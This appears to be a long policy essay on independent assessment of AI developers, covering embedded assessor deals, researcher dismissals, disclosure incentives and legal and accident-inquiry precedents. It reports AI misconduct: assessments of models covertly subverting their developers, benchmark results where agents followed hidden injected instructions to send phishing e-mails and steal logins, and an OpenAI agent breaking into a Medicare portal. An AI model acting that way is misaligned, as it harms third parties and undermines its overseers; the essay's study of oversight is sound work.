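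Anthropic's arrangement has three tiers. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which the assessor can publicly challenge. The third tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and adds access much like an employee's.

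The six METR employees on the team have company computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors may also work with its competitors, but generally tries to share relevant details after an internal review if the matter is important enough. METR must keep the team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

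Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The written terms give METR strong rights, but Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive. If the categories cover those details, Anthropic could again remove the most informative evidence. The November report on research speed doesn't show whether these terms prevent that, because METR wrote it under a separate agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

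Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. A wrong claim on this subject could do more harm than on any other, yet SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. There is good reason to stop anyone from publishing dangerous biology, but a right of approval would also let Anthropic block a harmless sentence saying that its argument is weak. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

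### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI made a different agreement with each of its four assessors. They will work on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and on the safeguards that should catch it when it doesn't. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

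Apollo will send six people for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in full. The claims are that training didn't reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers, that strong tests fail to bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are well suited to outside assessment because each is specific enough to be proved false. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining questions, and each will list what Apollo couldn't assess.

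METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two also have a preliminary agreement on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

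Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail, including that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' time.

Goodfire's agreement looks more like consulting. Its interpretability researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what they learn. The work could make the models safer, but it isn't set up to check OpenAI's public claims.

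The most detailed terms are those of METR at Anthropic and of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Selected alignment tests and related records |
| Staff contact | Much like a colleague's | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others after telling OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
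| Attestation | No such rule reported | Needed for facts known only from staff | No such rule reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | None reported | None over the report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Describing the limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations | May report refused requests and the effect of restrictions |

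Attestation is the most unusual of these terms. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can't publish it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI from an engineer who misremembers or repeats a rumour. But when Apollo can't establish the fact independently, OpenAI decides whether its own employee's statement can be published. In court, a witness can contradict an employer without the employer's permission. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so refusing has some downside for OpenAI.

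Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is more restrictive than any redaction rule in the table. It will have access to at least one such model, but the public will learn only about released ones, which outsiders can already study to some extent. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also raise disputes about access and redactions. The committee could press OpenAI to fix a problem that the public never hears about. The committee is part of the organisation under examination, though Transluce describes it as independent.

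Letting assessors describe the limits on their work asks little of a developer and is very useful to readers. In the July pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. A reader of such a summary can't tell whether it is complete or heavily cut. If assessors may disclose important redactions and normally do so, the absence of such a notice is reassuring. OpenAI's November terms are better than its July ones because they give both Apollo and Transluce this right.

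### Altman's September promise

Altman promised on 12 September that independent assessors would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. After the November announcement, critics said the assessors would not have that access. Von Arx said their access was very narrow, only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

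Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more broadly that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that OpenAI has given each assessor different terms. The magazine is hardly neutral, since its publisher has sued OpenAI, as it discloses. But its account of the staff-approval rule for Transluce matches what Transluce says about its own team, and readers can see that OpenAI has a lot of control without relying on the magazine's opinion.

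OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can seek official confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

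The critics are right that the pilot doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no reason to understate what it negotiated. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge, and he hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

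Narrow access is still useful, so OpenAI's reply has some merit. Apollo can find that a training run rewarded deception without reading everyone's messages, but it needs those messages, or something like them, to find a problem that nobody put on its list. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the four assessments about the questions OpenAI agreed to, but much less about whether those were the right questions.

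Anthropic's stated terms come closer to its own promise, with real but fairly specific restrictions on architecture and customer data. The public knows these terms mainly from Anthropic's own announcement, and METR's first reports under them will be better evidence of how they work. Both of METR's November reports came from the earlier, separate project. Transluce doesn't begin at OpenAI until December, so its findings can't appear before 2027 if it uses the full six weeks.

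### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor gains little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

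Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking any intellectual property. According to the researchers' open letter, cited in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

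OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced five weeks later.

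Outsiders can't tell which account is correct. OpenAI is asking them to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Anthropic did the same with its redactions, but an outside assessor had seen the evidence in that case, and none has in this one. Companies have a good reason to keep personnel files private, but OpenAI could let someone independent read this one and say whether it supports the company's explanation.

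Wang wrote that the message to staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. An engineer may become more careful without deciding who is right. If even the official contact can lose his job over how he spoke to an assessor, being on an approved list gives limited protection.

Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor who can talk to all of them. The assessor then has about an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it to 5%, the assessor's chance falls to about 40%. If nobody is afraid but the assessor can talk to only two of the ten, it is 36%. With both fear and restricted access, it is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a short list of approved staff can do about as much damage as widespread fear, and that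 the combination is much worse than either alone.

Clear rules would help honest employees as well as the company. OpenAI could state in writing which categories of information staff may not share with an assessor, and promise not to punish anyone for sharing anything else. Anthropic's three excluded categories are a start, since an engineer can check before speaking whether a fact concerns a customer, a lawyer's advice or the model's architecture. Private interviews, which METR asked for in October, would add some protection, but a company could still guess who disclosed a fact that only two people knew. In that case, an assessor may have to find a document that shows the same thing before publishing, even if its contract doesn't require one.

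## When the developer refuses to take part

When a developer refuses to take part, the assessor's finding may be wrong because the developer holds evidence that would have corrected it. Even if the finding is right, people may reject it as one-sided because the developer never responded to it.

When a developer refuses to take part, the investigator may lack facts and the finding may seem unfair. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. An investigator may get the missing facts from a customer or a former employee, but the developer can still say that nobody heard its side. If the facts are still missing, a scrupulously fair procedure may persuade readers to accept a finding that is wrong.

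A developer's refusal may be evidence against its safety claims, since a company with good results has a reason to show them. In law, this is called an adverse inference, when a court treats a party's refusal to give evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt that party. Whether the inference is sound for AI developers depends on why they refuse.

### When silence is informative

In the example of a developer with a safety score from 1 to 5, readers could infer the worst score from the developer's silence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces this argument to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The argument relies on readers acting on their suspicion in a way that makes concealment unprofitable. An insurer can do this by charging more to a driver who won't show a driving record. A customer who suspects the worst of a silent AI developer but buys its product anyway gives it no reason to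 disclose its score.

The argument also depends on disclosure being free. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Jovanovic and Verrecchia with showing in the early 1980s that if disclosure has a cost, everyone below some threshold discloses nothing.

Suppose that companies' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each company gains in proportion to how safe people think it is, and that a neutral audit costs 0.2 on the same scale. Before any audits, people expect every company's safety to be 0.5, so companies above 0.7 gain from an audit even after paying for it. Once they have been audited, the average among the unaudited companies is 0.35, so companies above 0.55 get audited too. The average then falls to 0.275, and companies above 0.475 also get audited.

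The process stops at 0.4. A company at that level would be left with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 after an audit, and 0.2 is also the average among the companies below it, so it gains nothing from the audit. Silence is a bad sign, but a silent company could be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and a reader who assumes it is the worst possible company will usually be wrong.

The threshold in this example is twice the cost. At a cost of 0.05, only companies with a safety below 0.1 stay silent, while at 0.5 or more nobody has an audit and readers learn nothing from silence. Cheaper audits therefore make silence more informative. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states the general condition that everyone can be brought to disclose only if nobody's cost exceeds the value of what they would reveal. A company with a safety of 0.1 fails that condition, since paying 0.2 would leave it worse off than being taken for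 the least safe company. For an AI developer, the cost includes staff time, delay and the risk of leaks as well as the fee.

Other things weaken the inference even when an audit is free:

- **Some companies have other reasons for secrecy.** A company with no test results may be unable to prove that it has none, a problem that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes, and it may be just as unable to prove that a contract or a security rule keeps it quiet. Suppose a quarter of companies, safe and unsafe alike, can't take part. Every other company below one third then hides among them. Half of the silent companies had no choice, and the average safety of the silent ones is one third.
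- **Some readers don't notice silence.** Suppose that an audit costs 0.2 again and half of the readers go on expecting 0.5 from a company that has published nothing. The threshold then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so inattentive readers allow half as many companies again to stay silent.
- **The evidence may be old.** *Information Divergence* studies information that was exact when someone collected it but has since aged. People with fresh observations pay to certify them, and people with stale ones stay silent. A silent AI developer may have good tests of last year's model and none of the current one.

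OpenAI's response to California's subpoenas is much weaker evidence than a refusal to talk to METR would be, because a company has other reasons to be guarded with a prosecutor.

### Harsh scores and best guesses

Raters of AI developers have to decide how to score a company that provides no evidence. Buck Shlegeris sees this as a dilemma. If raters give bad scores for withholding evidence, companies have a reason to be open, but the scores are no longer honest estimates of risk. If raters give their best guess, a company that is doing worse than they would guess is better off hiding it.

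The earlier example, with an audit that costs 0.2, shows how large the difference can be.

| Score for a silent company | Companies that stay silent | Their true average | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, assuming the worst | Below 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 too low |
| 0.2, a best guess that allows for silence | Below 0.4 | 0.2 | None on average |
| 0.5, the average for the industry | Below 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 too high |

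The harsh rule looks good here. It leaves half as many companies silent as the accurate guess does, and its scores are only slightly too low, because nearly every reasonably safe company has come forward. But if a quarter of companies can't take part, regardless of how safe they are, five out of every eight zeros go to companies that had no choice, and those companies have an average safety of 0.5.

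People who know the facts will notice such mistakes. AI Lab Watch first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, then said they found the ratings less credible. He expects harsh scores to be easiest to discredit among employees and others with private information, who can be told that the rater has no idea what is going on. This is a serious drawback because employees are often best placed to press a company to improve.

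Shlegeris thinks it may still be possible to win support for ratings that assume the worst, and that assessors should plausibly try. A rater could avoid some of the trouble by publishing two scores, one for how much evidence the company supplied and another for the likely level of risk, with a range. Google's staff would have had little reason to object to a low evidence score and a wide range for security. Companies' incentive to disclose would then depend on whether customers and governments cared about the evidence score. A government could strengthen that incentive by refusing to buy from companies that scored badly on evidence.

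### States that stayed away from court

International courts face the same problem, because they can't force a state to attend. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. Nicaragua accused the United States of mining its ports and of arming and directing the contras, rebels fighting its government. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument in November, and announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part.

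When a state doesn't appear before the International Court of Justice, Article 53 of the Court's statute lets the other side ask for a decision in its favour, but the Court must first satisfy itself that the claim is well founded in fact and law. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges explained that this requires the same certainty as in any other case, and convincing evidence of the facts "so far as the nature of the case permits". The absent state is still bound by the judgment, and the Court can't let it profit from staying away.

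The Court sent the United States the transcripts and documents, and the judges questioned Nicaragua's witnesses themselves. The judges acknowledged that their inquiries could not fully make up for a missing party, which loses the chance to present its own evidence and to counter its opponent's allegations.

That loss mattered most for the American defence. Schwebel writes in *Celebrating a Fraud on the Court* that Nicaragua easily proved the mining and the support for the contras, because the United States had acknowledged both. The United States said it was defending El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua was arming. Nicaragua's foreign minister denied this in an affidavit, but when questioned by the bench, Nicaragua's main witness on the subject accepted that the Nicaraguan government had been involved in supplying arms in late 1980 and early 1981. The Court still found too little evidence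 to hold the government responsible for any flow of arms.

In 1993 an explosion at a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua, exposed a store of the Salvadoran rebels' weapons, including surface-to-air missiles, and investigators then found more. Schwebel, a judge who had dissented in 1986, concludes that Nicaragua deceived the Court. Reichler (2012), one of Nicaragua's lawyers in the case, answers that Schwebel "goes too far" in calling this fraud. The weapons are good evidence that the rebels used Nicaraguan territory. But one rebel faction claimed sole responsibility for them, and a discovery in 1993 doesn't by itself prove what the government was doing before 1986. Whoever is right, the United States had given up its best opportunity to challenge the affidavit before the Court ruled.

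Article 53 suits a dispute in which the absent party is the accused. If a critic says a developer ignored warnings, the critic should have to prove it, whether or not the developer answers. A developer that publishes a safety claim is in Nicaragua's position, because it wants others to accept that claim. If it won't support the claim, an assessor can call it unproven without inferring that the model is dangerous. This avoids part of Shlegeris's dilemma, since "unproven" is accurate even for a company with excellent safeguards that it refuses to show.

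China refused to take part in an arbitration that the Philippines began in January 2013 over rights at sea, the legal status of various reefs and rocks, and the conduct of Chinese ships and builders. *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016) calls China's position "non-acceptance and non-participation". China returned the tribunal's letters and paid none of the costs, so the Philippines paid both shares. The rules were much like Article 53, and the award describes how the tribunal tried to satisfy itself of the facts.

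The tribunal sent the Philippines 26 questions about points it considered poorly covered. It hired a technical expert, partly to criticise the evidence of the Philippines' own experts, and commissioned reports from three coral reef ecologists and a sea captain. Staff searched British archives for nineteenth-century naval surveys and French archives for records from the 1930s, to learn what the reefs had looked like before anyone built on them. The tribunal worked out China's likely arguments from official statements and treated a Chinese position paper as a formal objection to its jurisdiction. It also invited China to comment at each stage. It asked China for any environmental study it had made of its building work, but China declined to comment, and neither the tribunal nor its experts could find a copy.

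Someone assessing an AI developer could copy most of the South China Sea tribunal's methods. They could send the developer every question and factual finding, publish the questions that went unanswered, and hire someone to challenge the critics' evidence. But the tribunal had sources that China didn't control, such as British naval surveys, whereas a developer's training records may exist only on its own computers. If so, the finding would be much less reliable, even if the assessor were just as careful.

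The tribunal's care did not win China over either. Two months before the ruling, the head of the treaty department at China's foreign ministry said that it "would certainly be invalid". Because he argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, better evidence about coral could not have changed his mind. A fair procedure is more likely to persuade people who haven't yet taken a side. If a company refuses to recognise an AI inquiry, the investigators should therefore write for the company's customers, insurers and regulators.

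### The inquiry into the Gaza war

A United Nations inquiry into the Gaza war of December 2008 and January 2009 suffered both harms, though people still disagree about the first. The UN Human Rights Council appointed four people, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, to investigate. Israel refused to cooperate. In September 2009 the mission reported evidence of possible war crimes by both Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian group in control of Gaza. One of its central allegations was that Israel had deliberately killed civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge reconsiders key point in report that accused Israel of war crimes* (2011).

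In *Reconsidering the Goldstone Report on Israel and war crimes*, Goldstone (2011) wrote that his report "would have been a different document" if he had known then what he knew by 2011. The mission had inferred intent where it had no evidence for any other reasonable explanation. Israeli military investigations had since indicated to him that Israel did not target civilians as a matter of policy. In the most serious case, shelling killed some 29 members of one family in their home, apparently after a commander misread a drone image. Goldstone regretted that the mission had lacked such evidence, which he thought would probably have influenced its findings on intent.

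The other three members disagreed. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Goldstone report* (2011), they wrote that nothing of substance had appeared that would change the report's findings. Israel's roughly 400 inquiries were mostly operational reviews by people from the same command structure as those under investigation. They had led to 52 criminal investigations and, by then, two convictions, one for stealing a credit card. More than a third of the 36 Gaza incidents in the report were still unresolved or had no clear status, and a UN follow-up committee had found no sign that Israel was investigating those who planned and ordered the operation.

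Goldstone and his colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give evidence that the absent party had produced about itself. The evidence could be true, but the mission had never had a chance to test it. A party that stays out of an inquiry can wait for the conclusions and then release material that contradicts them when it chooses. An AI developer could do the same after a critical report. The assessor's best protection is to request the evidence by a published deadline and to test late evidence as strictly as if it had arrived on time.

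Israeli officials treated Goldstone's article as a vindication. The Israeli government's *Behind the Headlines* said that he had refuted his own report and complained that people had used it only against Israel. Israel's absence was one reason for rejecting the findings, but there were others. Goldstone himself wrote that the Council's original mandate was skewed against Israel and that he had insisted on changing it. The Jewish Chronicle reported that Christine Chinkin, one of the members, had signed a letter accusing Israel of war crimes in Gaza before she joined. An inquiry that expects a refusal needs to be especially careful about whom it appoints, because a party that boycotts it will look for other reasons to dismiss it.

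Intent is the hardest thing to establish without cooperation. Witnesses can describe a bombardment, and Hugging Face's records could show an outsider much of what OpenAI's agents did there. But the reasons a commander gave an order, or a company left a safeguard switched off, may be recorded only in files they won't release. An assessor without those files should report the conduct as a finding and the motive as an inference, and say what evidence would change that inference.

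### Testing and rating developers from outside

Some AI developers can't prevent a test by refusing to take part. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, describes how CAISI, the American government's testers, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission. NIST's announcement mentions no contribution from DeepSeek.

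CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing e-mails and stole login details.

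Developers sometimes know about settings that outsiders miss, as OpenAI did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, so DeepSeek might have raised some of its scores if it had taken part. Settings alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 94% and 8%, though a business using DeepSeek's models might add filters that CAISI's test didn't include. NIST's claim about cost is weaker. It says DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the figure it gives is for one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

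The announcement also makes the results easy to dismiss as partisan. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, called the exercise an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that American AI "dominates". CAISI may be neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it works for a government that wants both to beat DeepSeek. Readers can check the security results themselves by downloading the same models and trying the jailbreaks, but they can't repeat every test because some of the benchmarks were private to CAISI.

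Outsiders can learn far less from a company's model about how the company itself behaves, so safety indices rate companies mostly on what they publish. Shlegeris says that AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings of risk management all make companies easy to compare. This puts pressure on a company that has published no safety framework when its rivals have. But a rater who can't see inside the company may reward a well-written policy that nobody follows and mark down a careful company that publishes little.

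These raters also have to decide whether to rate current risks, a company's preparation for later ones, or both. Shlegeris points out that current risks may stay unimportant until shortly before they become severe, so a good score today may offer little reassurance. Judging preparation relies on contested assumptions about the future, which gives a company another reason to dispute a low score. SaferAI rates only preparation, while the other two indices cover both.

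Working from public evidence makes it easier to be blunt. Shlegeris says that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with AI developers, and that being cut off by them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR depends more on invitations and has admitted that this affected how it edited its report on the Hugging Face attack. A developer that refuses access therefore loses some influence over the tone of what people write about it.

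### Safe harbours for independent researchers

Companies that keep their models on their own computers can close a researcher's account, which DeepSeek couldn't do to CAISI. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, in effect threatening researchers with bans or even lawsuits. For example, the terms didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for national security threats. Companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

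Stanford HAI proposes a *safe harbour*, a commitment that protects people who test a system in good faith. Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software already have similar protection from companies' promises, established customs for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection for work on AI safety.

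A developer could reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. A safe harbour can exclude them by requiring people to report dangerous flaws privately first, to leave other users' data alone and to stop once they have shown that an attack works. The developer could still block an account while it checked who was using it, as long as it restored access quickly and someone independent could hear an appeal.

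A safe harbour gives nobody access to training records or unreleased models, so it can't replace an agreement with the developer or a law that compels an audit. It does make a lack of reported flaws more informative. When researchers are free to test a model and publish their results, a year without serious reports is some evidence that flaws are hard to find. Without that protection, researchers may have found flaws and kept quiet to avoid losing their accounts.

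## When the people affected have no part in the inquiry

An affected party is anyone whose interests depend on an inquiry's finding, including the developer, its users, the victims of incidents and the wider public. A developer that stays out of the inquiry has usually chosen to, but the others often have no choice because the developer and the assessor agree on the questions between themselves.

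The people affected may hold evidence that nobody else has, they may have a right to be heard, and no expert can decide for them how much risk is acceptable. Each of these arguments for involving them supports a different kind of participation, and each fails in some cases.

### Server logs in Canberra

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government e-mails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't e-mail Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read some program files and settings, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

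Services Australia could check OpenAI's account itself. Its security team confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. The team then checked the agency's logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI's e-mail left out. An assessor with access only to OpenAI's files could not have made that comparison.

However, the agency had held those logs for almost 12 weeks without noticing the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI knew where to look, and the agency had a separate record of what happened there.

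Victims' records can also help investigators estimate how many incidents neither the developer nor the victims have found. Suppose a developer's review finds 100 break-ins, and victims searching their own logs find 40, of which 30 are also on the developer's list. The developer has then found 75% of the break-ins that victims found. If it found the same share of all break-ins, there were about 133, and about 23 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because break-ins that are hard for the developer to detect may also be hard for victims to detect. The method works only with break-ins that victims found before the developer told them, and no developer should delay a warning to improve the estimate. But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so even a rough estimate of how many incidents remain undiscovered would be useful.

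The argument for including affected people because they have evidence fails when they know nothing relevant. The future victims of an engineered virus can't say whether Claude Mythos 5.1 would help to make it, and Medicare's patients can't say whether OpenAI's training rewarded deception. Even when affected people do have evidence, that mainly supports interviewing them and asking for their records. They need a larger role only if the investigators may be asking the wrong questions, because participants, unlike witnesses, can raise questions the investigators missed.

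### The right to a hearing

Courts in many countries follow the rule that nobody should lose a case without a chance to respond. The rule depends on the decision affecting that person. An assessor's report doesn't take away anyone's legal rights, so people have a weaker claim to a hearing than they would in court.

The right to respond before publication becomes stronger if the report blames someone. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. If an investigator concluded that Services Australia's poor security had contributed to the break-in, the agency should have a chance to respond before publication, just as OpenAI should. The right is easier to apply to an identifiable victim such as Services Australia than to a population. Millions of people can't each respond, so somebody has to represent them, and they may not agree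 on who.

### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose an assessor establishes that running an agent for a year carries a 2% chance of a serious break-in at someone else's website. The developer gains 10 units from running the agent and would lose 100 in a break-in, for an average gain of 8. The website's owner gains nothing from the agent and would lose 50, for an average loss of 1. Both accept the 2% figure and calculate correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable. The developer could pay the owner 2 units, and on average both would be better off than if the agent didn't run. But the developer has no reason to offer the money if it can settle the matter with the assessor alone.

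Many findings contain no such judgement. Whether a safeguard stopped 94% of attacks is a question of fact, and a vote by the people affected would not help answer it. Calling a risk "low" is partly a judgement, and calling it "acceptable" is almost entirely one. This argument therefore supports involving the public in setting thresholds, but not in measuring whether a model has reached them.

In principle, elected governments should set the thresholds, since the people who turn up to a consultation represent only themselves. But where no law sets a threshold, the developer does, as Anthropic did when it reworded CB-2. Opinion polls don't supply a threshold either. In an August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but those figures give little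 indication of how many break-ins they would accept.

### Experiments on being heard

People also seem to value a hearing for its own sake. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, who both worked on the 1973 experiment with law students, summarized several years of research on this in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, which means choosing and presenting the evidence. In one of their experiments, students played a business game that ended in a hearing on whether one team had cheated. Some students had their own lawyer, while for others a single lawyer presented the case for both sides. The researchers had decided the verdicts in advance. Students with their own lawyer thought the procedure fairer and were more satisfied, whether they won or lost.

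Lind and other colleagues (1978) found a similar preference among students in France and West Germany, where judges do more of the questioning. This suggests that the preference doesn't just reflect what Americans are used to seeing in court.

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted control over the evidence because it gave them a better chance of a fair result. But in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), they recommended leaving both the process and the decision to a neutral third party when the dispute is about what is true. For disputes about how to divide something, they thought the people in dispute should control the evidence. On that view, a neutral investigator should find out what OpenAI's agents did, and the people who would bear the risk should have more say in whether OpenAI may run such agents again.

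Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley asked in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) whether people still value being heard when it can't change anything. They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal for how much work to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke too late to have any effect, then those who never spoke. A feeling of influence explained part of the benefit of speaking, but not why speaking too late seemed fairer than having no say.

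This result is a concern for anyone designing a public consultation, because a developer could approve a release, invite critics to a meeting the next day, and be thought fairer without changing anything. The experiments measured how fair a procedure felt to students with little at stake. They didn't measure whether it led to a better decision, and a person can feel well treated by an inquiry that got the facts wrong.

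Being heard may not make people satisfied with the result. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw (1985) found that the perceived fairness of an outcome explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with it as the perceived fairness of the procedure. Lind and Tyler concluded that procedure matters most to what people think of the institution. Consulting people may therefore improve a developer's reputation more reliably than it makes them accept the risk.

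### The party system in accident investigations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long admitted some of those affected by an accident to its inquiries and excluded others. After a serious accident, it chooses "parties" from the organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved and that can supply technical experts. In an airline crash, these typically include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, takes part by law.

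| | Helps to gather facts | May propose findings | Decides the probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes, and leads the work | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturers, operators and unions admitted as parties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Victims' families | As witnesses | Not as parties | No |
| Lawyers and insurers for either side | No | Not as party representatives | No |

The parties' experts work in groups under NTSB staff, examining wreckage, reading records and interviewing witnesses. The NTSB's rules keep out anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and a party can't send a lawyer as its representative. A 1996 law requires the NTSB to brief families before it briefs the public and to let them attend its hearings, but it doesn't make them parties.

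The NTSB has a small staff and can't employ a specialist in every aircraft. A manufacturer that helps find a defect can also start fixing it before the final report. The argument for keeping lawyers out is that engineers may talk more freely when the inquiry is about preventing another accident rather than deciding who pays. For the same reason, federal law bars the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

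Critics object that the companies have interests too. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the NTSB commissioned from the research institute RAND, warned that many parties expect to be defendants in lawsuits over the same accident and may try to influence the inquiry. It recommended that the NTSB use independent experts more. Families also complain that a manufacturer's engineers see evidence long before the families' lawyers do.

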